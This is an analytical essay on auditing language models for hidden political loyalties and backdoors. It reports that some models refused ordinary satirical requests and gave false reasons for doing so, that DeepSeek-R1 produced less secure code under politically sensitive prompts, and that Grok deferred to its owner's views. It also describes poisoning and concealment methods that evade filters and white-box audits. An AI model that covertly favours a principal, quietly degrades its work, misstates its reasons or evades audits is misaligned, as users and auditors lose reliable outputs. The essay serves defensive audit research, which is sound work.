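A test that can distinguish a suspect model from a clean one may be detecting only that someone retrained the suspect model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found the same limit with backdoors. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably identified the backdoor itself.

Minder and colleagues' method goes further because it gives some idea of what the new training was about. How much this helps depends on the chatbot's declared purpose. If an auditor interprets the activation differences of a bank's chatbot on weather reports and gets "Marlow", the bank would need to explain why. The same result from Marlow's own campaign chatbot would probably come from training on Marlow's speeches. A newspaper's chatbot trained to report fairly on the election might also produce the name.

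The method is also better at finding a topic than an attitude towards it. For the models trained on harmful advice, an agent could earn a passing grade by naming medicine or finance without noticing that the advice was bad. The agent reliably recognised that something was wrong in three of the six models without sending any prompts. An auditor who found Marlow's name would still have to test whether the chatbot favoured him, but could test one principal instead of a long list. Lamerton and Roger's audits did better once the auditors had the name, so a name could be the most useful thing activations provide.

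A loyalty might also be hard to see among the effects of ordinary development. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training leaves little or no readable trace, and that training for a moderately specialised field leaves a weaker trace than they found in their narrowly trained model organisms. They conclude that these organisms are unrealistic stand-ins for models that have learned many things at once. A developer that included loyalty conversations in its general chat training would produce a model quite unlike the 33 in their study.

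### Whether the trace survives an attempt to remove it

If the trace comes from overfitting to uniform data, more varied data should weaken it, and Minder and colleagues found that it does. They kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added ordinary web text. Just 4,000 samples of web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade fell below passing. With twice as much web text, steering with the difference produced text that was barely more similar to the fine-tuning data than normal answers were.

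The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. In a small Llama model, the first 4,000 samples removed the trace but also markedly weakened the false belief. The trade-off was much milder in the other two models, though in one of them some telltale words never quite disappeared. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models stayed loyal, which suggests that a loyalty can tolerate a good deal of mixing, although their ordinary data was chats rather than web text.

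A drift penalty like the one Soligo and colleagues used to confine bad medical advice might not have the same effect, because it directly restricts changes only in a model's outputs, not in its activations. But in *AuditBench*, concealment training aimed only at the models' answers was enough to hinder white-box tools.

Removing signs of overfitting doesn't answer Kwon's argument, because activations produced by weighing the principal's interests would be harder to remove without removing the loyalty. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) provides some related evidence. The researchers trained models to use a secret while refusing to reveal it, on the premise that a model must represent a secret internally to use it. One model gave hints about the word "gold" but refused to name it. When the researchers translated its intermediate activations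 during a refusal into the words those activations made most likely, "gold" was among them.

This worked without a matched control, but the researchers chose that example for its clarity. White-box methods did best on only one of their three kinds of secret, while black-box techniques such as prefilling did best on the other two. The auditor also knew what sort of secret to look for. The models were using their secrets, or at least discussing them, during the tests, so the results provide little evidence about whether these methods would detect a loyalty that stays dormant while the model answers cooking questions.

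An installer can test a model against published detection methods before releasing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies partly on backdoors responding to inexact copies of their triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore such copies. The benchmark of detection methods also includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. But a model that passes today's tests may still be detectable, and the white-box theorems don't cover a loyalty installed by fine-tuning. If the auditors keep a copy of the weights, they can examine Marlow's chatbot again with methods that didn't exist when its maker checked it.

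## Political favour observed in deployed models

Nobody has shown that a commercial model has a secret loyalty, but users and researchers have found several that favour a person or a government. This favour can come from the developer's training (intended or not), from a company's standing instructions to the model, called the *system prompt*, or from public text the model learned from. Outsiders have trouble telling these sources apart. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects the training data, the supported languages and the moderation policies all at once.

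### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, within days of Musk's company xAI releasing Grok 4, users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving an opinion. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. *Grok* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, traces the discovery through Howard and two others to a user called @micah_erfan.

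Willison asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The log showed that Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". When Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch found the same behaviour on other controversial subjects.

Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's views was fairly narrow. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports no such search when Grok was asked for the best type of mango. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. The habit was also inconsistent, since for another user Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

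Grok readily gave Willison its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to use sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok treated Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. It said Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. This fits the effect of the wording, since a question about what "one" should do isn't about Grok's opinion. But the explanation is the developer's own, and xAI had not published the training and testing documentation that some competitors provide.

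xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, it had said that a fix to the model itself was in the works. The distinction matters because an instruction can suppress a habit without removing the tendency behind it.

Users noticed Grok searching for Musk's opinions because the searches appeared on screen, and there is no sign that anyone had tried to hide this. If training had instead put Musk's opinions into the weights, Grok would not have needed to search. Willison would have seen only the word "Israel", an answer that a model with no loyalty to Musk might also have given.

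### Answers that favour Beijing in Chinese

In a 2026 *Nature* article, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues studied favour that models absorb from public text. They asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. In a blinded comparison, nine human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time, where no difference would give 50%. An auditor would need about 30 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

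To find the cause, the researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included such text.

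To test whether this text could change a model's answers, researchers gave Llama-2-13b, an open model, further training on state-coordinated documents. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. It had called China an autocracy before the extra training and called it a democracy afterwards. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers advise caution about this result because a model is more strongly influenced by the text it was trained on last.

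The pattern extends beyond China. In a study of 37 countries, models asked about those with less press freedom gave answers more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Developers had retired the tested models by the time the article appeared, so the team repeated the work on current ones. Messing (2026), a member of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and this favour.

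The researchers have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models. Without that intention, the favour is a by-product of censorship and not a secret loyalty. But if a government published the same articles in order to shape models, the models would give the same answers, so no test of a model can show whether the favour was intended.

Measuring only the gap between a model's answers in different languages can also underestimate its bias. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, strongly favoured China in both English and Chinese, and was the most favourable of nine current models in each language. Some of that bias may be deliberate and public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

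### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares models' willingness to criticise different governments. The Board reviews content decisions at Meta, which funds it through an independent trust, and one of the ten models it tested was Meta's. The study covers ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or don't enforce them.

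The researchers chose four leaders or institutions in each place and made seven requests about each, five times per model. This produced 13,524 usable responses. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address. They also supplied their own short system prompt, so the instructions in the companies' own chatbots can't explain the results.

The models refused 14% of requests for protest flyers or satirical limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between models.

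| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The effect also depended on the task. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests involving violence. An auditor who tested only those requests would have found no difference in refusals.

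Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, but the reasons it gave were unreliable. At one point it claimed that it wouldn't write such a flyer about any political leader, yet it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Only the comparison with these matched requests showed that the claim was false.

Comparing only Xi with Trump isn't enough to show that the model was loyal to Xi. It also refused every flyer against the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king, who have no obvious common cause with him. An auditor testing for loyalty to one ruler therefore needs controls that include other rulers about whom models are cautious. Speech laws don't fully explain the refusals either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, against an average of 7.5% for the other permissive places.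 The Board says it can't determine whether the differences come from training text, later safety training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these.

The DeepSeek models came closer to favouring a particular government. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's clear opinions about China's authorities were favourable, compared with 2% of Grok 4 Fast's 60. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China but 2% of those about Turkey. However, the Board counted advice against protesting as favourable, and such advice can simply be a warning. Across all ten models, 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% in permissive ones.

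### DeepSeek's insecure code

The most covert of these effects appeared in generated code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 without an outside filter. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it sells security products and its report ends with an invitation to try them.

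CrowdStrike's researchers took 50 programming tasks and ran each one five times with each of 121 variations of the system prompt, which named a supposed customer or location irrelevant to the task. Another language model graded the code for security flaws, and it correctly judged whether code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also graded. Without any added detail, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

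Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad case, since the company gives no comparable rate for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. Some caution is reasonable. Each variation produced 250 answers, and if the 19% also rests on 250, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. Chance is less likely to explain the wider pattern, because CrowdStrike reports significant increases for several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned Falun Gong movement.

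DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning and then answered with a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow the Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, with worse code as a side effect. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, but CrowdStrike presents this explanation as speculation and did not test it.

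An attacker working for Beijing might want this behaviour, and a customer would be unlikely to notice it. One flawed program looks like an ordinary mistake, and one of DeepSeek-R1's insecure programs came with a claim that it followed PayPal's best practices. CrowdStrike could detect the pattern only by comparing thousands of answers. DeepSeek had made that possible by publishing the weights, and the report contains no sign that the company had tried to hide the effect.

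### Why the known cases are the visible ones

Suppose ten deployed models favour some politician openly and ten others do so in carefully hidden ways. If users find nine of the open cases and none of the hidden ones, the public record contains the same nine cases it would if the hidden loyalties didn't exist. The record therefore can't show how common hidden favour is or whether it usually leaves traces.

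The same problem limits what a clean audit can establish. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that Marlow's chatbot favours him. If the audit would catch open favour 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion of open favour to about 0.6%. If it would catch a concealed loyalty only 5% of the time, the same result lowers the suspicion of concealed loyalty only to about 9.5%. Lamerton and Roger's scripted audits suggest that a 5% detection rate is plausible.

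The systematic studies are less affected by this problem than the Grok case, because the researchers chose their questions in advance and reported where they found no difference. But they still tested for bias where they expected to find it, and would not have thought to test for loyalty to a little-known party donor. CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political biases it tested were to some extent "easy to anticipate and thus prove".

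Obvious favour can at least give a reason to look further, though a developer that wanted to hide its favour would begin by removing any flattery. Uren mentions Grok's claims in late 2025 that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. He found them hilarious, but they made him wonder how far to trust Grok's answers on matters where Musk has something to lose.

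## Training data, training records and removal without detection

An auditor who finds nothing in a finished model can still examine how its developer made it. A loyalty that doesn't show in the model's conversations or activations may have required thousands of conspicuous training examples or an unapproved change to the weights. If the auditor finds nothing in the training data or records either, a buyer can sometimes use the model in a way that stops a backdoor from working, without knowing whether there is one.

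### How many examples a loyalty needs

Poisoned examples are harder to find when an attacker needs only a few of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many it takes to plant a simple backdoor during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to make them write gibberish after a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, but with 100 it did not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor took no more poisoned documents to plant. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

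Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This fits Lamerton and Roger's finding that their models stayed loyal when the poisoned data was diluted.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a general loyalty probably needs far more poisoned data than a trigger does, which would give a filter more chances to catch some of it. Kwon calls the amount uncertain, and researchers have hardly tested the claim. Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours and leave open whether complex ones need more data. Their 250 documents aren't comparable with the roughly 60,000 conversations that Lamerton and Roger used, because the documents went into pre-training and the conversations into fine-tuning. A fairer comparison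 is with the fixed phrase that Lamerton and Roger trained by the same method as their loyalty, using fewer than 900 examples. But 90 biographical answers were enough to give another model Hitler's whole character, which supports the commenter who expects a loyalty to need little training. None of these experiments shows the minimum number of examples needed to install a loyalty.

An insider might not need poisoned examples. Some developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, and Kwon points out that someone who changed those principles might instil a general goal directly. An auditor should therefore ask for the principles as well as the training examples.

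It is also unclear how many backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test this. Banerjee and Aarne report one case from outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training, and users could then bypass DeepSeek-R1's safety training.

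### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger tested whether a language model could find their poisoned conversations. They took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned | Harmless |
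|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The share of top-rated conversations (those rated 5) that were poisoned fell from 71% to 33% because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. The drop doesn't mean that the screening became less accurate, since two harmless conversations received the top rating in every sample. The researchers did not report how many poisoned conversations received lower ratings, but the three samples should have contained about 22, and only nine were rated 5.

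Lamerton and Roger note that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, but in a large dataset an auditor would first have to pick it out from the false alarms. If a million conversations included 1,000 poisoned ones, a screening model with roughly the same error rates would flag about 400 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. Because the poisoned conversations train a loyalty, the 400 would tend to favour the same person, so counting the names in the flagged conversations might bring Marlow to the auditor's attention. The samples in this experiment were too small to make such projections reliable.

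The conversations in the experiment were also unusually easy to recognise, because they encouraged sabotage and political violence. The training data for the steering model might consist of fair-looking summaries and slightly dull speeches. Kwon is more persuaded by the argument that a loyalty needs many examples than by the argument that each example would look suspicious.

Filtering pre-training data is harder because there is so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter must publish 25,000 if the filter catches 99% of them, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Even 250,000 documents would be only about three millionths of the text used to train a very large model. By the same arithmetic, a loyalty that needed 60,000 documents would require 60 million against the better filter, and an attacker could hardly spread that many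 across the web unnoticed. The filter must also leave clean text alone, because wrongly removing 1% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens would lose the developer a trillion tokens.

The calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of getting through the filter. An employee who has studied the filter could write documents that it always passes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filter's design secret, dividing knowledge of it among several teams, and regularly planting known bad examples to check that the filter still catches them.

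### Favour that survives filtering

A filter that examines content can work only if the content reveals the favour. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, sometimes became fond of cats too. Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking model learned from number lists in a similar way.

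Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and one open model. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may not occur when a developer trains all of a model's weights. According to Kwon, the original effect also required both models to come from the same base model.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack without that restriction. In an example that Kwon describes, a model told to love the United Kingdom answered general questions, and the researchers removed every answer that openly referred to the country. Models from other families still came to favour the United Kingdom after training on the remaining answers. The attack survived eleven defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.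 It even survived screening by a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. The researchers also used the method to plant behaviours triggered by a password. Kwon reports that the researchers could not identify what in the data carried the preference.

In the example, they transferred a liking for a country. The trained model names the United Kingdom when asked for its favourite country, but this doesn't show that it would slant a briefing to help the British government, or wait for a good moment to do so. Kwon says the gap between such a preference and strategic loyalty is large, and considers whether the method could bridge it one of the most important open questions in the field. But a liking may be enough to affect an election, because a chatbot that spoke a little more warmly of Marlow to ten million voters could help him without any strategy.

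A liking that affects many answers is also easier to find in the finished model. Kwon reports that directly questioning the models partly succeeded where the data defences had failed, though it worked less well when a password controlled the behaviour. Draganov and colleagues recommend white-box methods and audits after training in addition to data defences. An auditor should therefore test the model even if the training data looks clean.

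### Records of data, code and weights

Records of where training data came from can help when the data look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model wrote each artificial training example, partly because of subliminal learning. If the developer also kept the instructions given to that model, an auditor of the British example would find an instruction to love the United Kingdom, even though the filtered answers showed no trace of it.

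Several of their other proposals rely on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight in a model changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The table applies Banerjee and Aarne's main proposals to Marlow's chatbot.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date of each web document | A burst of pro-Marlow pages from one source | Pages spread over many sites and months |
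| Model that wrote each artificial example | Training data from a model that favours Marlow | Favour in a model that nobody has audited |
| Log of every change to the dataset | Who added or removed examples | Poison in the original data |
| Saved copies of the weights, with error rates | Sudden damage between two copies | A careful edit that leaves ordinary answers unchanged |
| Signed hashes of the weights | A swap or edit after approval | A loyalty already present at approval |
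| Settings, random numbers and data for each training step | Whether repeating the training produces the same model | Poison in the data for both runs |

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lower priority than poisoned data because such changes are easier to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model's error rate jump compared with the developer's saved copies. But both of these methods damage the model. Someone planting a backdoor will try to preserve the model's ordinary performance, as the signature backdoor from the 2022 theorem does, so the error rate may not change.

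A hash of the approved weights would expose even that backdoor if somebody added it after the developer recorded the hash. The theorem limits only what a tester can learn by querying the model, not by comparing the file with a trusted earlier version. Banerjee and Aarne regard signed hashes as the most promising defence against an attacker who replaces the whole model. They suggest repeating the check while the model is in use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

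Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. One copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so keeping a copy from each of 100,000 training steps would require 14 million gigabytes. If training were exactly repeatable, an auditor could instead rerun selected parts and compare the results. At present, two runs with the same data and settings can produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

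Records of the data alone aren't enough because, as Kaneko's list of routes shows, an attacker could also put a secret rule into a model through the random numbers or by editing the weights. If the developer recorded the starting value of a standard random number generator, an auditor could regenerate the starting weights and check that nobody had replaced them with specially chosen ones.

Complete records would also make a matched control easier to obtain. An auditor who suspected one supplier's conversations could repeat the fine-tuning without them and compare the two models, without first proving that any particular conversation was poisoned. Repeating the training would be affordable for many fine-tuning runs but rarely for pre-training.

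### When the developer is the suspect

These records offer the best protection when the developer is honest and the attacker is an outsider or a junior employee. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve any dataset change or model release, with logs that nobody can alter. But they warn that senior executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The records therefore offer less protection if the head of the company wants its chatbot to favour Marlow, because the people who keep them work for that person.

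An executive may not need to falsify any records to train a political loyalty into a model. The records could correctly show that the company bought a set of political conversations, that two managers approved it and that the released model matches the signed hash. An auditor would learn that the company had followed its procedures, but would still have to judge whether the conversations taught the model a loyalty.

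Outsiders could make the records harder to rewrite later by having the company give every party a hash of the dataset on the day training begins. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but an auditor who later gained access could check that the company was presenting the same files. It wouldn't prove that the company had trained on those files and no others. An outside auditor would have to observe or repeat the training to establish that.

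Kwon thinks that at most leading developers, defenders are closer to being able to test only the finished model than to being able to inspect all the training data through tamper-proof records. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would include details of the training process, but an opposition party has no right to demand such an audit. It could, however, ask for one to be required before a public body buys the model.

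### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't get a reliable audit or reliable records might still be able to make a backdoor harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In one of their examples, a tax authority buys a model to select returns for investigation, and the supplier has secretly set it up to clear everyone on a list of favoured people.

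Suppose the people on the list are Marlow's donors and, for simplicity, that the correct risk score is 10 plus 2 for every thousand pounds of deductions claimed. A donor who claims £30,000 should score 70, but the model gives 0. Instead of using that score, the authority runs the model on two random invented returns. The model gives 20 for deductions of £5,000 and 34 for £12,000. A straight line through those two points gives the correct score of 70 at £30,000. One of the invented returns might set off the backdoor, so the authority repeats the calculation with other pairs and takes the median.

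Real returns contain many numbers, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the one in question. Each of the two, taken alone, is a typical random input, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs is unlikely to have corrupted both. Defences that add a little noise to the input, by contrast, fail if the attacker has corrupted everything nearby.

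The method works without checking whether the model has a backdoor and needs only black-box access, so it works equally well against a backdoor that cryptography makes undetectable. It guarantees that the final answers will be essentially the same whether or not the supplier was honest, though they can still contain ordinary errors. With the basic linear method described above, a dishonest supplier can also push a chosen person's score up or down, but only within a fixed margin of error.

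The proofs cover three kinds of task:

| Correct answers are close to | How the method works | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of the inputs | Draws a line through answers at two other points | Small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs |
| A polynomial of degree d | Fits a curve through answers at d + 1 other points | Errors grow much faster as d rises |
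| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | Finds the patterns that matter, then measures their weights again from fresh data | Needs labelled examples and produces a whole new model |

A Fourier-heavy function is a sum of simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. Each pattern depends on whether the number of "yes" values among a chosen set of inputs is odd or even. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

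The basic linear method can magnify errors so much that, with 50 inputs, the model's answers must be accurate to within a thousandth of the error the buyer will accept in the result. If the noise in the correct answers is not malicious, a refined version magnifies errors less and stops the supplier from pushing a chosen person's score up or down on average. The linear method is still useful because the number of questions doesn't increase with the number of inputs, whereas training a new linear model takes more examples as the number of inputs grows.

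The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on most inputs, which the buyer can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to follow one of the patterns in the table, which the buyer generally has to assume. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make no assumption about how the supplier built the model.

Language models don't meet these conditions. No known formula gives the right summary of a debate from the right answers to several random, unrelated questions. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a simple mathematical space, which isn't true of conversations. There is also no single correct speech against which a buyer could measure accuracy. The researchers leave the search for broader classes of real tasks with suitable patterns to future work, and suggest that access to a model's internals might help.

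Users of language models can try cruder methods that lack the guarantee. A company could have a second model reword each message before the chatbot receives it, which would often destroy a password but would do little against a loyalty that responds to the message's meaning. Users can also train the model further on clean data. When Souly and colleagues tried this on models that switched from English to German after a trigger, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training. Other backdoors, including those in the sleeper agents, have survived further training.

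Even if researchers extended the proofs to language, the proofs would fit the slogan model better than the steering model. The method uses a model's honest answers to correct the rest, so most of the answers must be honest. If a chatbot leans slightly towards Marlow in most of its answers about politics, combining those answers will reproduce the lean.
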